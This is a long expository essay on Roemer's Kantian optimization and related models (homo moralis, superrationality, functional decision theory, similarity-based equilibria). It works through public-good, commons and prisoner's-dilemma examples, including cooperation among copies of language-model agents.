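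Huang and colleagues build the shared reward into the agents, so that each maximizes its own payoff plus λ times the group's total. In simulations where language-model agents managed a commons, groups with this shared reward earned more in total than selfish groups, and their resource survived more often, with every kind of contract and every model tested. Huang and colleagues also warn that selfish agents can exploit the cooperative ones unless there is a way to certify which agents are cooperative. Kantian agents have the same problem, so using a shared reward instead of the Kantian rule does not avoid it.

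### Can a change of preferences replace the rule?

Roemer concedes that when all agents are alike, a Kantian agent often behaves like a Nash optimizer with suitably generous preferences. According to *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism* (Roemer, 2018), the simple Kantian equilibrium of a symmetric game is always a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player maximizes the sum of the payoffs. If Kantian agents always behaved like such Nash optimizers, Roemer's rule would be equivalent to having generous preferences.

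The prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 7 illustrates this, with two qualifications. Kantian players who randomize cooperate with probability 5/6. If one player does this, the expected total is 6.17 whether the other cooperates or defects, so the Kantian outcome is a Nash equilibrium when both players want to maximize the total. But the game also has better equilibria, in which one player defects, the other cooperates, and the total is 7. And if the players cannot randomize, the Kantian outcome is not always an equilibrium. In this game, the best common action is then to cooperate, for a total of 6, and either player could raise the total to 7 by defecting.

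Roemer proves that the equivalence fails when agents differ. His theorem covers economies in which two fishers keep their own catch, with any preferences about fish and work and any lake, as long as payoffs are concave and each extra hour of fishing brings in less than the last. No single formula can convert the two fishers' payoffs into a new payoff for each that leads Nash optimizers to the multiplicative Kantian equilibrium in all of these economies.

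The lake example helps to explain the proof. At the Kantian equilibrium, A works 3 hours and B works 6. If A worked slightly longer, the total catch would grow at a rate of 3 fish per hour, but A's own catch would grow at 6 per hour because its share of the total would grow too. Three of those six fish would compensate A for the extra work, and the other three would come out of B's catch. Near an efficient outcome, then, extra work amounts to a transfer of fish from B to A. If A is a Nash optimizer, it will refrain from the extra work only if its new payoff gives B's fish exactly the same weight as A's.

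With quasi-linear payoffs, one more fish adds one unit to the payoff of whoever gets it, so a shared reward that sums the payoffs rises equally whichever agent gets the fish. With other payoffs, the value of one more fish can depend on how much an agent has already eaten and worked. Roemer constructs two situations in which neither agent's payoff changes from one to the other, but the value of one more fish does. Suppose a fish adds one unit to either agent's payoff in the first situation, but one unit to A's and two to B's in the second. The reward formula would have to give a unit of B's payoff the same weight as a unit of A's in the first situation and half the weight in the second. It cannot do this because it uses only the two payoffs, which are the same in both situations.

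Roemer also proves that the formula can fail when the two fishers' preferences are fixed and only the lake varies. His example gives the fishers different Cobb–Douglas preferences, in which the payoff is a product of powers of consumption and leisure. But if the fishers have identical preferences and each maximizes the sum of their payoffs, the symmetric Nash equilibrium is the Kantian outcome. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish Kantian players from Nash players who maximize the total payoff in experiments that give all participants the same payoffs.

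The theorem matters less to a designer of agents than to an economist who wants one explanation for how people cooperate in different economies. A designer who knows the lake and the fishers can tailor a reward to them. Roemer objects that this requires knowing the cooperative outcome in advance, whereas Kantian agents can find it themselves. But many artificial rewards measure everything in one unit, such as money or computing time. If that unit is always worth the same to every agent, payoffs are quasi-linear and the agents' total payoff works as a shared reward.

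### Cooperation without altruism

A Nash optimizer that maximizes the total reward is an altruist in the economist's sense, since it values what the others get. Roemer's cooperators don't need to care about the others, like the deer hunters who each want only their own share of the meat. A Kantian fisher decides against fishing 5% longer because her catch would suffer if everyone else did the same. She doesn't consider how her extra fishing would affect the others.

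Walker and Ostrom, whose experiment supplied the commons game, describe social dilemmas as a conflict between narrow self-interest and the interests of the group. Roemer thinks this confuses cooperation with altruism and would lead a social engineer to teach the wrong lesson. He argues that people rarely care deeply about strangers but can apply a sense of fairness to millions of them.

Making Kantian agents altruistic does not change what they contribute in the public good game. Suppose each agent adds α times the others' payoffs to its own. A Nash optimizer then contributes 1 + 9α, which rises from 1 to 10 as α goes from 0 to 1. A Kantian agent contributes 10 at every α. When all ten agents act alike, their payoffs rise and fall together, so giving weight to the others' payoffs does not change which common action is best.

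Roemer proves a more general version in which agents can differ in how altruistic they are. Each agent i maximizes its own payoff plus αᵢ times a measure of social welfare that rises with everyone's payoff. The multiplicative Kantian equilibria do not depend on the values of αᵢ, and neither do the additive ones. Suppose that at an equilibrium a small common rescaling would raise social welfare. Every altruist would favour it unless it lowered the altruist's own payoff, so it must lower every altruist's payoff. It must also leave the other agents' payoffs unchanged, or they would want to rescale. But then no one's payoff would rise, so social welfare could not rise either. The same argument rules out a rescaling that would lower social welfare. A small rescaling therefore leaves social welfare unchanged, so each agent's own payoff must already be as high as a common rescaling can make it.

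An observer therefore cannot tell from a Kantian equilibrium whether the agents care about each other. Altruists may also be unhappy with the outcome. At the Kantian equilibrium on the lake, A gets 18 and B gets 36. If both wanted equal payoffs, they would like B to give A 9 fish, but rescaling their hours cannot do that. They would have to change the rule for sharing the catch.

### Homo moralis

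Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, put universalization into an agent's preferences. They were studying which preferences natural selection would favour, and their model led them to an agent that wants a high payoff but also wants to do what would be right if others did the same. Let π(x, y) be the payoff to an agent that plays x while the other plays y. A *homo moralis* maximizes

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

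where κ, the degree of morality, is between 0 and 1. The formula mixes the agent's actual payoff with the payoff it would get if the other agent acted likewise. At κ = 0, the agent is an ordinary Nash optimizer. At κ = 1, it ignores what the other does and picks the simple Kantian action.

In the public good game with two agents, π(x, y) is x + y − x²/2, so a homo moralis maximizes

(1 − κ) × (x + y − x²/2) + κ × (2x − x²/2)

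If an agent contributing x adds one more unit, it gains 1 − κ from the actual payoff and 2κ from the imagined one, a total of 1 + κ, and loses x. It therefore contributes 1 + κ, where the gain equals the loss. Two agents with κ = 0 each contribute 1 and earn 1.5, two with κ = 0.5 each contribute 1.5 and earn 1.875, and two with κ = 1 each contribute 2 and earn 2.

Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, extend the definition to larger groups. The agent imagines that each of the others copies its action with probability κ and otherwise keeps to their own. In the public good game with ten agents, an agent expects 9κ copies of each extra unit it contributes, so it contributes 1 + 9κ. An altruist with α equal to κ contributes the same amount, so contributions alone would not distinguish the two. Alger and Weibull find the same equivalence in a public good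 game with different payoffs.

In the prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium for moralists once κ reaches 1/2, but for altruists only once α reaches 2/3. The thresholds differ because the altruist counts the 3 points that its defection would cost the other player, while the moralist counts the 4 points by which defecting alone beats defecting together.

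A little altruism or morality can also be worse than none. Alger and Weibull consider an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 10, mutual cooperation gives each player 6, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Sufficiently patient selfish players can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect forever after any defection. Altruists with α between 1/4 and 2/3 cannot, because they care too much about each other to carry out the threat but not enough to cooperate without it. By the same formulas, moralists with κ between 1/3 and 1/2 have the same problem.

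At κ = 1, Alger and Weibull's homo moralis turns the Kantian rule into a preference. This is consistent with Roemer's theorem, which covers formulas that use only the payoffs agents actually get, because a homo moralis also needs the payoff from an imagined outcome. Whether universalizing belongs to an agent's preferences or to its way of choosing is partly a matter of definition. Developers can use either description, and *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) used homo moralis as a target for fine-tuning a language model.

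### When all agents already have the same payoff

Nobody can free ride in a common-payoff game, and the best outcome is a Nash equilibrium because no agent can raise the shared reward above its maximum. But the Kantian rule can still help agents coordinate.

Suppose two programs exchange files in either an old or a new format. Each gets 2 if both use the new format, 1 if both use the old one, and 0 if their formats differ. If both use the old format, neither can gain by switching alone. An altruistic program would not switch alone either, because that would hurt the other program too. A Kantian agent compares both programs using the old format with both using the new one, and chooses the new one. A homo moralis switches if κ is above 1/2, because it values switching at 2κ and staying at 1. Alger and Weibull conclude more generally that morality can eliminate inefficient equilibria in coordination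 games, while altruism cannot.

The Kantian rule does not help agents choose between two equally good formats. If ten agents each pick one at random, the probability that they all match is 1 in 512. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* shows that, in a class of symmetric games, players' expected payoff can fall by a factor of up to r^(k−1) when k players choose at random among r equally good Kantian actions. For ten players and two actions, that factor is 512.

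Adding the Kantian rule to a shared reward can make the outcome worse. Suppose the two fishers in the lake example each receive their combined payoff, start with equal hours and use the multiplicative rule. They agree on the best common factor and work 4.36 hours each, for a total payoff of 52.36. This is a Kantian equilibrium because no further rescaling by a common factor raises the total. But B tires more slowly than A and should work longer. A Nash optimizer in B's place would work more, since another hour from B raises the total, and two Nash optimizers that take turns adjusting their hours would reach a total of 54. Monotonicity, the condition that made Kantian equilibria efficient, fails here because more work by one fisher raises the shared payoff at some points and lowers it at others.

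### Work that has to be divided

The damage is greater when the agents need to do entirely different things. Imagine two agents and two tasks, where both agents get 1 if they choose different tasks and 0 if they choose the same one. Whichever task a Kantian agent imagines both of them doing, the payoff is 0. If the agents can randomize, and each picks the first task with probability p, they choose different tasks with probability

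2p(1 − p)

This is largest at p = 1/2, where each agent's expected payoff is 1/2. With assigned roles, each would get 1 every time. Nash optimizers do well here if one can see the other's choice, because the one that moves later takes the remaining task.

Larger teams fare much worse under a common lottery. With ten agents and ten tasks that all need doing, the best common strategy is for each agent to pick each task with probability one tenth. The agents then cover all ten tasks about once in 2,756 tries.

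The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised a puzzle of this kind for many players, the Platonia dilemma. Each of twenty people may send in their name for a prize. A person wins only by being the only one to do so, and if nobody sends a name, or if two or more people do, there is no prize. "Everyone sends" and "nobody sends" are equally useless. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* works out what happens if all n players send their names with the same probability p. Each player wins with probability

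p(1 − p)^(n−1)

which is largest at p = 1/n. With twenty players, each should send a name one time in twenty and wins with a probability of about 1.9%. Somebody wins about 38% of the time, so the best common lottery wastes the prize in more than three out of five attempts. A draw that picked exactly one sender would give each player a 5% chance.

A shared reward does not solve the Platonia dilemma by itself either. If all twenty people would split the prize, having exactly one sender is a Nash equilibrium, but there are twenty such equilibria and the shared reward gives the players no basis for choosing among them. Having three or more senders is also a Nash equilibrium, because the group would still win nothing if one of them withdrew.

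Even finding the best common lottery can be difficult. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* proves that this is NP-hard for symmetric two-player games with many actions, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The tasks and the Platonia dilemma are easy because the answer follows from their symmetry.

### Universalizing a policy instead of an action

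The natural fix is to universalize a policy that tells an agent what to do in each role it might have. For the two tasks, this could be "agent 1 does the first task and agent 2 does the second". Both agents follow the same policy, do different tasks and get 1. In the Platonia dilemma, the policy could be "send your name if a shared random draw picks your number". *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* formalizes policies like these as one program that every agent runs, with the agent's own number and shared random bits as inputs.

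Roemer already reasons in this way about games with unequal roles, including the trust game. In his version of the dictator game, a coin toss decides which of two players will divide a dollar. A player who would keep x as the dictator, and who wants both players to follow the same policy, has an expected utility of

½u(x) + ½u(1 − x)

where u(x) is the utility of receiving x. If the player dislikes risk, this is largest at x = ½, so each would split the dollar equally. A player who is indifferent to risk finds every division equally good, and the rule does not select one. The ultimatum game adds a chance for the other player to refuse the offer, in which case neither gets anything. There a policy has to cover both what to offer and what to accept, and Roemer again arrives at an equal split.

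For this to work, the agents have to agree on who has which role and which policy to follow. Swapping the two tasks gives an equally good assignment, and if each agent follows a different assignment, both end up on the same task. A company that runs both agents can set the assignment with one line of configuration, while agents from different owners need a convention or some communication.

The agents also have to evaluate the policy as if they did not yet know their roles. Otherwise, each agent in the public good game could exempt itself while still formally asking what everyone should do. Agent 7, for example, could universalize "everyone contributes except agent 7". The lottery in Roemer's dictator game prevents this, because a player who might end up in either role has to take both into account.

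This brings the rule closer to a shared reward. A risk-neutral agent that is equally likely to get any role wants the policy with the highest average payoff across the roles, which is also the policy with the highest total. Unlike with a shared reward, however, each agent still has its own payoff after it learns its role. This does no harm with the two tasks, since an agent that abandons its task gets 0. In the Platonia dilemma, a player who wasn't drawn gains nothing by also sending a name, because two names cancel the prize. But in the public good game, an agent whose role is to contribute 10 would still be better off contributing 1.

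## When an agent has reason to ask what everyone should do

The tenth agent earns more by contributing 1 to the public good than by contributing 10, whatever the other nine contribute. It would like everyone to contribute 10, but it controls only its own contribution, so it needs a reason to evaluate its action as if everyone would take the same one.

One answer is that the agent's choice may tell it what the others will choose. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the argument runs as follows:

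1. Both agents face the same situation.
2. They reason in the same way.
3. So they will reach the same conclusion, and the only possible outcomes are that both cooperate or both defect.
4. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so each should cooperate.

An agent whose only possible payoffs are 3 and 1 should choose the 3. Whether those are the only possible payoffs depends on who the other agent is.

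### A copy, a similar model and a stranger

Suppose first that the other agent is an exact copy, running the same program on the same input with the same random numbers. The two will take the same action, just as two identical calculators show the same answer to the same sum even though neither affects the other.

Copies of a language model are often not certain to act alike. They share their weights, the numbers fixed in training, but each usually picks its words partly at random. If only the random draws differ, the copies have the same probability of cooperating but may still take different actions. The agent is then choosing a probability that all the copies share, as in Roemer's randomized equilibria. If one copy is instructed to buy and another to sell, their situations differ, and they would have to universalize a policy that covers both roles.

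Now suppose that the other agent is a similar model from another company. The two learned from much the same text and often agree, but frequent agreement does not by itself give either one a reason to ask what everyone should do. If each independently cooperates 95% of the time, their choices will match about 90% of the time. Yet when one defects, the other still cooperates 95% of the time.

What matters is how much the other agent's likely action varies with one's own. Let p be the probability that the other cooperates if the agent cooperates, and q the probability that the other cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating then yields 3p on average, and defecting yields 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. The argument supports cooperation only if

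3p > 1 + 4q

The probabilities in this table are made up, except for those of the exact copy.

| The other agent | p | q | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 0% | 3 | 1 |
| Similar model whose choice varies with the agent's | 90% | 30% | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Similar model that usually cooperates anyway | 95% | 95% | 2.85 | 4.8 |
| Unrelated agent | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 3 |

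An unrelated agent may face the same payoffs, so the first premise can hold for it too. But the deciding agent's own reasoning gives it no evidence about the other agent's choice, so p equals q and defecting always yields more.

### Superrationality and functional decision theory

Douglas Hofstadter, who devised the Platonia dilemma, called this way of thinking superrationality. In a 1983 passage quoted in *Kant-Q*, he argues that he is no different from anyone else as far as rational thinking goes, so reasoning that leads him to cooperate will lead everyone to cooperate. A superrational player can be entirely selfish, but *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* points out that the argument requires very strong assumptions about how rational the players are. It assumes that there is one correct answer and that everybody finds it. People who have studied the prisoner's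 dilemma for years still disagree about the answer, so a superrational player cannot count on even an intelligent opponent to make the same choice.

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in a 2018 paper, needs a narrower assumption. It says an agent should choose as if it were choosing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the agent plays against a twin that reasons exactly as it does. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. The agent asks how "this very course of reasoning" should conclude, and it cooperates because the twin's reasoning will reach the same conclusion. *Kant-Q* adds that AI agents can literally follow the same reasoning, because they can share source code.

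An agent that follows functional decision theory would defect against a program that always defects, because that program's action doesn't depend on the agent's procedure. An agent that plays the best common action would cooperate and get nothing. Roemer's rule leads to the same action as functional decision theory when the agents are copies, but it doesn't require the agent to check whether they are.

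Functional decision theory is less helpful when the other agent is a similar model from another company. Two networks with different weights never run exactly the same procedure, and there is no agreed standard for how similar their procedures must be for one agent's choice to count as the other's.

### The causal objection

Causal decision theorists reject the argument even for twins. They hold that an agent should judge an action by what it causes. When the agents play once without communicating, neither agent's action causes the other's. Defecting gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other does, so they conclude that the agent should defect.

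*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* cites two blunt versions of the objection. Jon Elster saw "magical thinking" in Kantian optimization because the agents act as if they could influence things outside their control, and Robert Frank called it "voodoo causation". The paper replies that people do reason this way and that the consequences are worth studying. This may be true, but it does not show that people are right to reason this way.

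A better reply is that an agent playing against its copy only has to notice that some outcomes cannot happen, without believing that it influences the copy. It cannot get the payoff of 5, because it would have to defect while the same program, with the same input, cooperated.

The causal theorist can answer that the copy's action is already settled. If the copy is going to defect, the agent could never have got 3, and cooperating would only have reduced its payoff from 1 to 0. The two sides disagree about which supposition an agent should use when it chooses. An experiment could not settle this, because both sides accept the same facts about the copies.

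A company that builds both agents can largely ignore it. When an engineer writes one program and runs two copies, that single decision causes both actions, so a causal decision theorist in the engineer's position would write a program that cooperates with its copies. An engineer who controls only one of the two agents does not have this reason to write a cooperative program.

People do seem to treat another person differently from an impersonal event, even when the payoffs are the same. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2017), in *Experiment-inspired comments on John Roemer's theory of cooperation*, describe an experiment in which participants chose between a circle and a square. In one version, their earnings also depended on the temperature in Istanbul:

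| | Below 16°C | Above 16°C |
|---|---|---|
| **Circle** | €10 | €1 |
| **Square** | €15 | €6 |

All 20 participants chose the square, which pays more at any temperature, and 17 gave that as their reason. In the other version, an anonymous participant's choice replaced the temperature, with a circle in the first column and a square in the second. This version is a prisoner's dilemma, and 13 of 46 participants chose the circle.

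Confusion is unlikely to explain the result, because the second table is no harder to read than the first. But the result does not show that the cooperators thought their choices were linked. When Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre asked cooperators in this and similar experiments for their reasons, the most common answer was that cooperating raised joint earnings. The second most common was that cooperating was the choice they would like everybody to make. Only a few said that they liked helping others at a cost to themselves.

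These answers partly support Roemer's view that cooperation does not depend on altruism. But he also saw no reason to think that group welfare motivated anyone in the trust game experiment discussed earlier. Joint earnings are a form of group welfare, and the cooperators mentioned them more often than the Kantian reason.

### Solidarity and trust

Roemer's case for the rule begins with solidarity, which Roemer defines as a fact about people's situation rather than a feeling: they share the same circumstances and have the same interests. The agents do not have to believe that their choices are linked. In a lecture, Roemer gives the example of the American Declaration of Independence. Each signer risked arrest or hanging but gained from every other signature, because more signatures made independence more likely. Benjamin Franklin urged the others to sign by telling them that they would either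 hang together or hang separately, which appealed to their own interests and did not require them to care about each other.

Roemer also connects the rule with fairness. In the ultimatum game, a coin toss decides who makes the offer. Roemer suggests that people reject low offers because a proposer who recognized that the toss was arbitrary would not make one. On this account, acting Kantian is a social norm among people in the same situation, and those who follow the norm punish those who break it. But punishment would also give a Nash optimizer a reason to comply, so the norm alone does not show that people optimize differently.

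People also have to trust each other. Roemer says in the lecture that a player who does not trust the other to cooperate will decide not to be Kantian. But how much trust achieves depends on the game. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre give an example of a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together:

| The player's choice | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | €10 | €1 |
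| **Hare** | €8 | €6 |

A hunter who trusts the other to hunt the stag does best by hunting it too, since that earns €10 instead of €8. In this game, trust gives even a Nash optimizer sufficient reason to cooperate. The same is true of Roemer's favourite examples of cooperation without altruism, in which two people hunt a deer or build a house together.

In the prisoner's dilemma, trust removes only one of the two reasons to defect. A player who is sure that the other will cooperate no longer fears getting 0, but can still get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. To explain why that player should settle for 3, Roemer needs something besides trust and self-interest, which could be a commitment to fairness or the belief that the other player will reach the same conclusion.

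Roemer himself uses that belief in the lecture. He says that if two players grew up in the same culture, each can expect the other to decide as they do, so each only has to compare both cooperating with both defecting. This is close to Hofstadter's argument. Roemer presents it as an explanation of how a common culture creates trust, but a player who merely trusts the other can still expect to gain by defecting. Expecting the other to make the same choice, whatever it is, removes that expected gain.

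### Is the rule rational or moral?

In 2015, Roemer described Kantian optimization as "not irrational". Philosophers and economists pressed him on this after he published *How We Cooperate*. *New issue EJPE now available* (Erasmus University Rotterdam, 2020) announced a symposium on the book in the *Erasmus Journal for Philosophy and Economics*. The symposium included "Kantian Kantian Optimization" by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, Itai Sher's paper on the normative aspects of Kantian equilibrium, and Peter Vallentyne's on the rationality of cooperation.

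In *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier*, Roemer (2020) concedes that he had been ambiguous about whether the rule is moral or is rational in some situations. Sloev and Lianos trace the debate to free riding. If Nash optimizers can earn more than Kantian agents, that raises the question of whether the Kantian agents must have some motive besides their own payoffs.

Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre call an agent rational if it has a consistent ranking of its options and picks the one it ranks highest. A Kantian agent meets this definition because it ranks each action by what it would earn if everyone took that action. But the definition is weak, since an agent that ranked its actions by what it would earn if everybody else did the opposite would also meet it. Whether an agent that wants a high payoff should rank its actions in the Kantian way depends on how the others'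 choices vary with its own.

Braham and van Hees also point out, and Roemer accepts, that his rule prescribes an action, whereas Kant's categorical imperative prescribes a maxim, or general principle, for choosing actions. The difference matters because a maxim can contain conditions. A passage that Tomasik quotes in *Interpreting the Categorical Imperative* makes a similar point about preserving human life, which is that there are many qualified maxims between "always" and "whenever you please" that most people would prefer to both.

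Two maxims for the prisoner's dilemma illustrate the problem this creates. The first is "always cooperate", and the second is "cooperate with agents that follow this maxim and defect against all others". Everyone gets 3 if everyone follows the first maxim, and also if everyone follows the second, so an agent that asks only what would happen if everyone followed a maxim has no basis for choosing between them. But against a Nash optimizer, the first maxim yields 0 and the second yields 1. An agent that chooses among maxims instead of actions can respond sensibly to free riders, for example with the conditional cooperation that Roemer models elsewhere, but it needs some further reason to prefer that response.

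### Universalizing as a choice

In *Universalizing and the we*, Studtmann and Gouri Suresh (2021) let players decide whether to universalize. They object that Roemer builds Kantian behaviour into the way agents optimize, and that Alger and Weibull fix it in advance as a degree of morality. Neither approach lets agents choose how moral to be, a choice Studtmann and Gouri Suresh consider essential to autonomy.

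Studtmann and Gouri Suresh's model adds a "psychic" payoff to the prisoner's dilemma. A player who universalizes feels as if the other player had made the same choice, and so gets a psychic payoff of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does. They compare this to forgiveness when the player cooperates against a defector, and to guilt when the player defects against a cooperator. A player who does not universalize feels only the material payoff.

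Universalizing and cooperating yields a certain psychic payoff of 3. Defecting without universalizing yields 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. If the other player cooperates with probability p, the two options are equally good when

5p + (1 − p) = 3

so p is 1/2. In general, p equals (R − P)/(T − P), where R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection and T the payoff from defecting alone. In the symmetric equilibrium, both players universalize and cooperate with this probability and otherwise defect. The game has two other equilibria, in which one player always cooperates and the other always defects. Studtmann and Gouri Suresh reject them because morality should demand the same of both players.

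Two such players each earn 2.25 on average in material terms, better than mutual defection but worse than the 3 that Roemer's agents get. Against a player who always defects, an autonomous player earns 0.5 and the defector earns 3, though the autonomous player's psychic payoff is still 3.

The formula leaves out a lone cooperator's payoff because a player who universalizes does not take it into account. If that payoff fell from 0 to −10, the players would still cooperate half the time, and their average material payoff would be −0.25, which is less than they would get if both always defected. *Universalizing and The We* acknowledges that its agents improve on mutual defection only in some prisoner's dilemmas.

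In the model, an agent could choose to universalize if doing so felt rewarding. A company could build such a reward into an AI agent, but it would still bear the material losses, so it would need a separate reason to include the reward.

In an earlier paper, *Endogenous Game Theoretic Deontology*, Gouri Suresh and Studtmann argue that an autonomous agent's actions must result from its own reason and not from contingent causes such as genetic similarity or culture. This seems to count against cooperating with another agent because it is a copy of oneself. A superrational agent could reply that it does act from reason, and that its similarity to the other agent is one of the facts it reasons about.

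### Degrees of similarity

Most pairs of AI agents fall somewhere between exact copies and complete strangers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) represents these cases with a number b from 0 to 1, which replaces κ in Alger and Weibull's formula for homo moralis. The formula mixes an agent's actual payoff with the payoff it would get if the other acted likewise. But κ describes how moral an agent is, while b is the weight the agent gives to the possibility that the other acts as it does. An agent with no moral preferences could have a high b because it is playing against a near copy.

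The paper proves that, for every b, every symmetric game with two players and two actions has an equilibrium of this kind in which both players use the same strategy. In the paper's stag hunt, hunting the stag together is the only symmetric equilibrium when b exceeds 3/5.

Applied to the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula makes both agents defect if b is at most 1/4 and cooperate every time if b is at least 2/3. In between, each cooperates with probability

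(4b − 1)/(1 + b)

At b = 1/2, for example, each cooperates two times in three. If the agents cannot randomize, b = 1/2 is enough for mutual cooperation, just as κ = 1/2 was for moralists. Full cooperation requires more similarity when they can randomize because an agent can then choose to defect only occasionally. Even if the other agent copies this strategy, the two will seldom defect at the same time, so the copying lowers each agent's payoff only slightly.

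In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues let each agent see, before playing, a single number that measures how much the agents' policies differ, possibly with some error. A natural policy is to cooperate if the number is below a threshold and defect otherwise.

Two Nash optimizers can choose this policy without believing that their actions are linked. Suppose that agents with the same policy always recognize each other as similar, and that an agent that switches to constant defection looks different with probability d. The defector gets 1 if the other agent notices and 5 if not, an average of 5 − 4d. Staying with the threshold policy yields 3, so switching gains nothing if d is at least 1/2. This avoids the causal objection, because changing one agent's policy affects what the other agent does.

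This result requires the agents to observe how similar they are. Oesterheld and colleagues assume, roughly, that an agent can play any strategy while looking as different as possible from its opponent. They prove that if either agent in an equilibrium ends up playing the strategy it keeps for dissimilar opponents, the two agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the original game, which in a prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

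The number also has to measure how similarly the two models choose in this particular game. If the owner of one copy retrains it to defect only here, the models may still agree on almost everything else, and a test of their general resemblance would not detect the change.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) starts from the agents' predictions instead. In what it calls an embedded equilibrium, an agent takes into account that its action may be informative about the others' actions. A dependency distribution describes this link by giving the probability of each combination of actions. For two perfectly similar agents in a prisoner's dilemma, "both cooperate" has probability 1 − ε and "both defect" has probability ε, where ε is tiny. The agents never act differently, so each can expect the other to match its action. Mutual cooperation is therefore an embedded equilibrium.

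The tiny probability of defection is needed because, if both agents were certain to cooperate, we could not condition on a defection, and the distribution would not determine what to expect after one. Agents that learn from experience have a similar difficulty. If two agents have always cooperated, neither has observed what the other does when one of them defects, so their record fits two unrelated cooperators as well as two copies of the same agent.

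In an example from the paper, two learning agents start with the same prior beliefs and converge to mutual cooperation under suitable settings. The paper also defines a subjective version of embedded equilibrium and proves that some behaviour stable in that version does not correspond to any embedded equilibrium. Agents might therefore keep cooperating because they believe in a nonexistent link between their choices.

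The Kantian rule is to choose as if everyone will act alike. For exact copies in the same situation, that assumption is true, so a copy that contributes 10 to the public good can count on the other nine to do the same. If one of the ten is a Nash optimizer, the assumption is false, because that agent contributes 1 whatever the rest do. The nine Kantian agents will still contribute 10 each if they keep following the Kantian rule, but they will not earn the 50 that made this choice look best.

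## What one Nash optimizer does to a Kantian group

With nine contributions of 10 and one of 1, the public good totals 91. Each Kantian agent earns 91 − 50 = 41, and the Nash optimizer earns 91 − 0.5 = 90.5.

These figures assume that the Kantian agents ignore what the tenth agent does. But once one member of the group visibly acts differently, it becomes unclear who counts as "everyone". Who is counted makes little difference to the payoffs in the public good game but a large difference in the commons game. The numbers for both games are original calculations from the payoffs given earlier, because the published models of mixed groups use other examples.

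### Three versions of the rule

Under the fixed rule, a Kantian agent plays the simple Kantian action whatever the others do. It contributes 10 to the public good or puts 4.5 tokens into the commons. It needs to know only the game and the number of players.

Under the whole-group test, the agent checks whether it would prefer everyone's current actions, including the Nash optimizer's, to be multiplied by a common factor. This is Roemer's multiplicative version of Kantian optimization, applied even though the Nash optimizer will not rescale its own action. The agent has to observe the others' actions but doesn't need to know their motives.

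Under the members-only test, the agent universalizes only over the other Kantian agents and takes the Nash optimizer's action as given. This requires it to know which agents are Kantian.

The Nash optimizer reasons in the same way in all three cases. The group is in equilibrium when the Nash optimizer cannot gain by changing its own action and no Kantian agent would like the change that its version of the rule has it imagine. *Moral Geometry* (2026) gives the conditions for one Nash optimizer, agent 1, and one Kantian agent, agent 2, under the whole-group test:

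∂V₁/∂x₁ = 0

x₁ × ∂V₂/∂x₁ + x₂ × ∂V₂/∂x₂ = 0

In the top line, agent 1 gains nothing from a small change in its own action, and in the bottom line, agent 2 gains nothing from changing both actions by the same small percentage. In what follows, all the Kantian agents in a group act alike, and so do all the Nash optimizers.

### The public good

The Kantian contributions change from version to version, but the Nash optimizer always contributes 1 because its best contribution does not depend on what the others do.

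Take the whole-group test first. The common factor that an agent favours takes its contribution from x to S/x, where S is again the total, so the agent is content when x² = S. With nine Kantian agents and one Nash optimizer, S is 9x + 1, which gives

x² = 9x + 1

and x is about 9.11. Under the members-only test, the agent instead imagines nine contributions of x next to the Nash optimizer's 1. Its payoff would be 9x + 1 − x²/2, which is largest at x = 9.

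| Ten agents | Each Kantian agent contributes | Each Kantian agent earns | Each Nash optimizer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Nash optimizer, fixed rule | 10 | 41 | 90.5 |
| One Nash optimizer, whole-group test | 9.11 | 41.5 | 82.5 |
| One Nash optimizer, members-only test | 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| All Kantian | 10 | 50 | – |
| All Nash | – | – | 9.5 |

Under the fixed rule, an agent that drops it gains 40.5, while each of the other nine loses 9. The nine still earn more than four times what they would in a group of Nash optimizers.

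Together, though, the other nine lose 81, exactly twice what the free rider gains. When everyone contributes 10, an agent that cuts its contribution slightly gains as much as the other nine lose together. Its gain from each further unit cut shrinks, reaching zero at a contribution of 1. The others still lose 9 per unit, so on average the free rider gains half of what they lose.

The choice of version hardly matters to the Kantian agents in this game. The members-only test gives them the highest payoff, since 9 is the best common contribution for nine agents when the tenth contributes 1 regardless. If they contribute 10 instead, each of them earns half a point less and the Nash optimizer earns 9 points more.

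### The commons

In the commons game, the Nash optimizer's best investment is 36 tokens minus half of what the others invest, so it invests more when they reduce their investment.

Under the fixed rule, seven Kantian agents put in 4.5 tokens each, 31.5 in all. The Nash optimizer responds by putting in 36 − 15.75 = 20.25 tokens. The pool then holds 51.75 tokens instead of 36, and the net return per token is about 0.051 instead of 0.09. Each Kantian agent gains 0.228, and the Nash optimizer gains 1.025.

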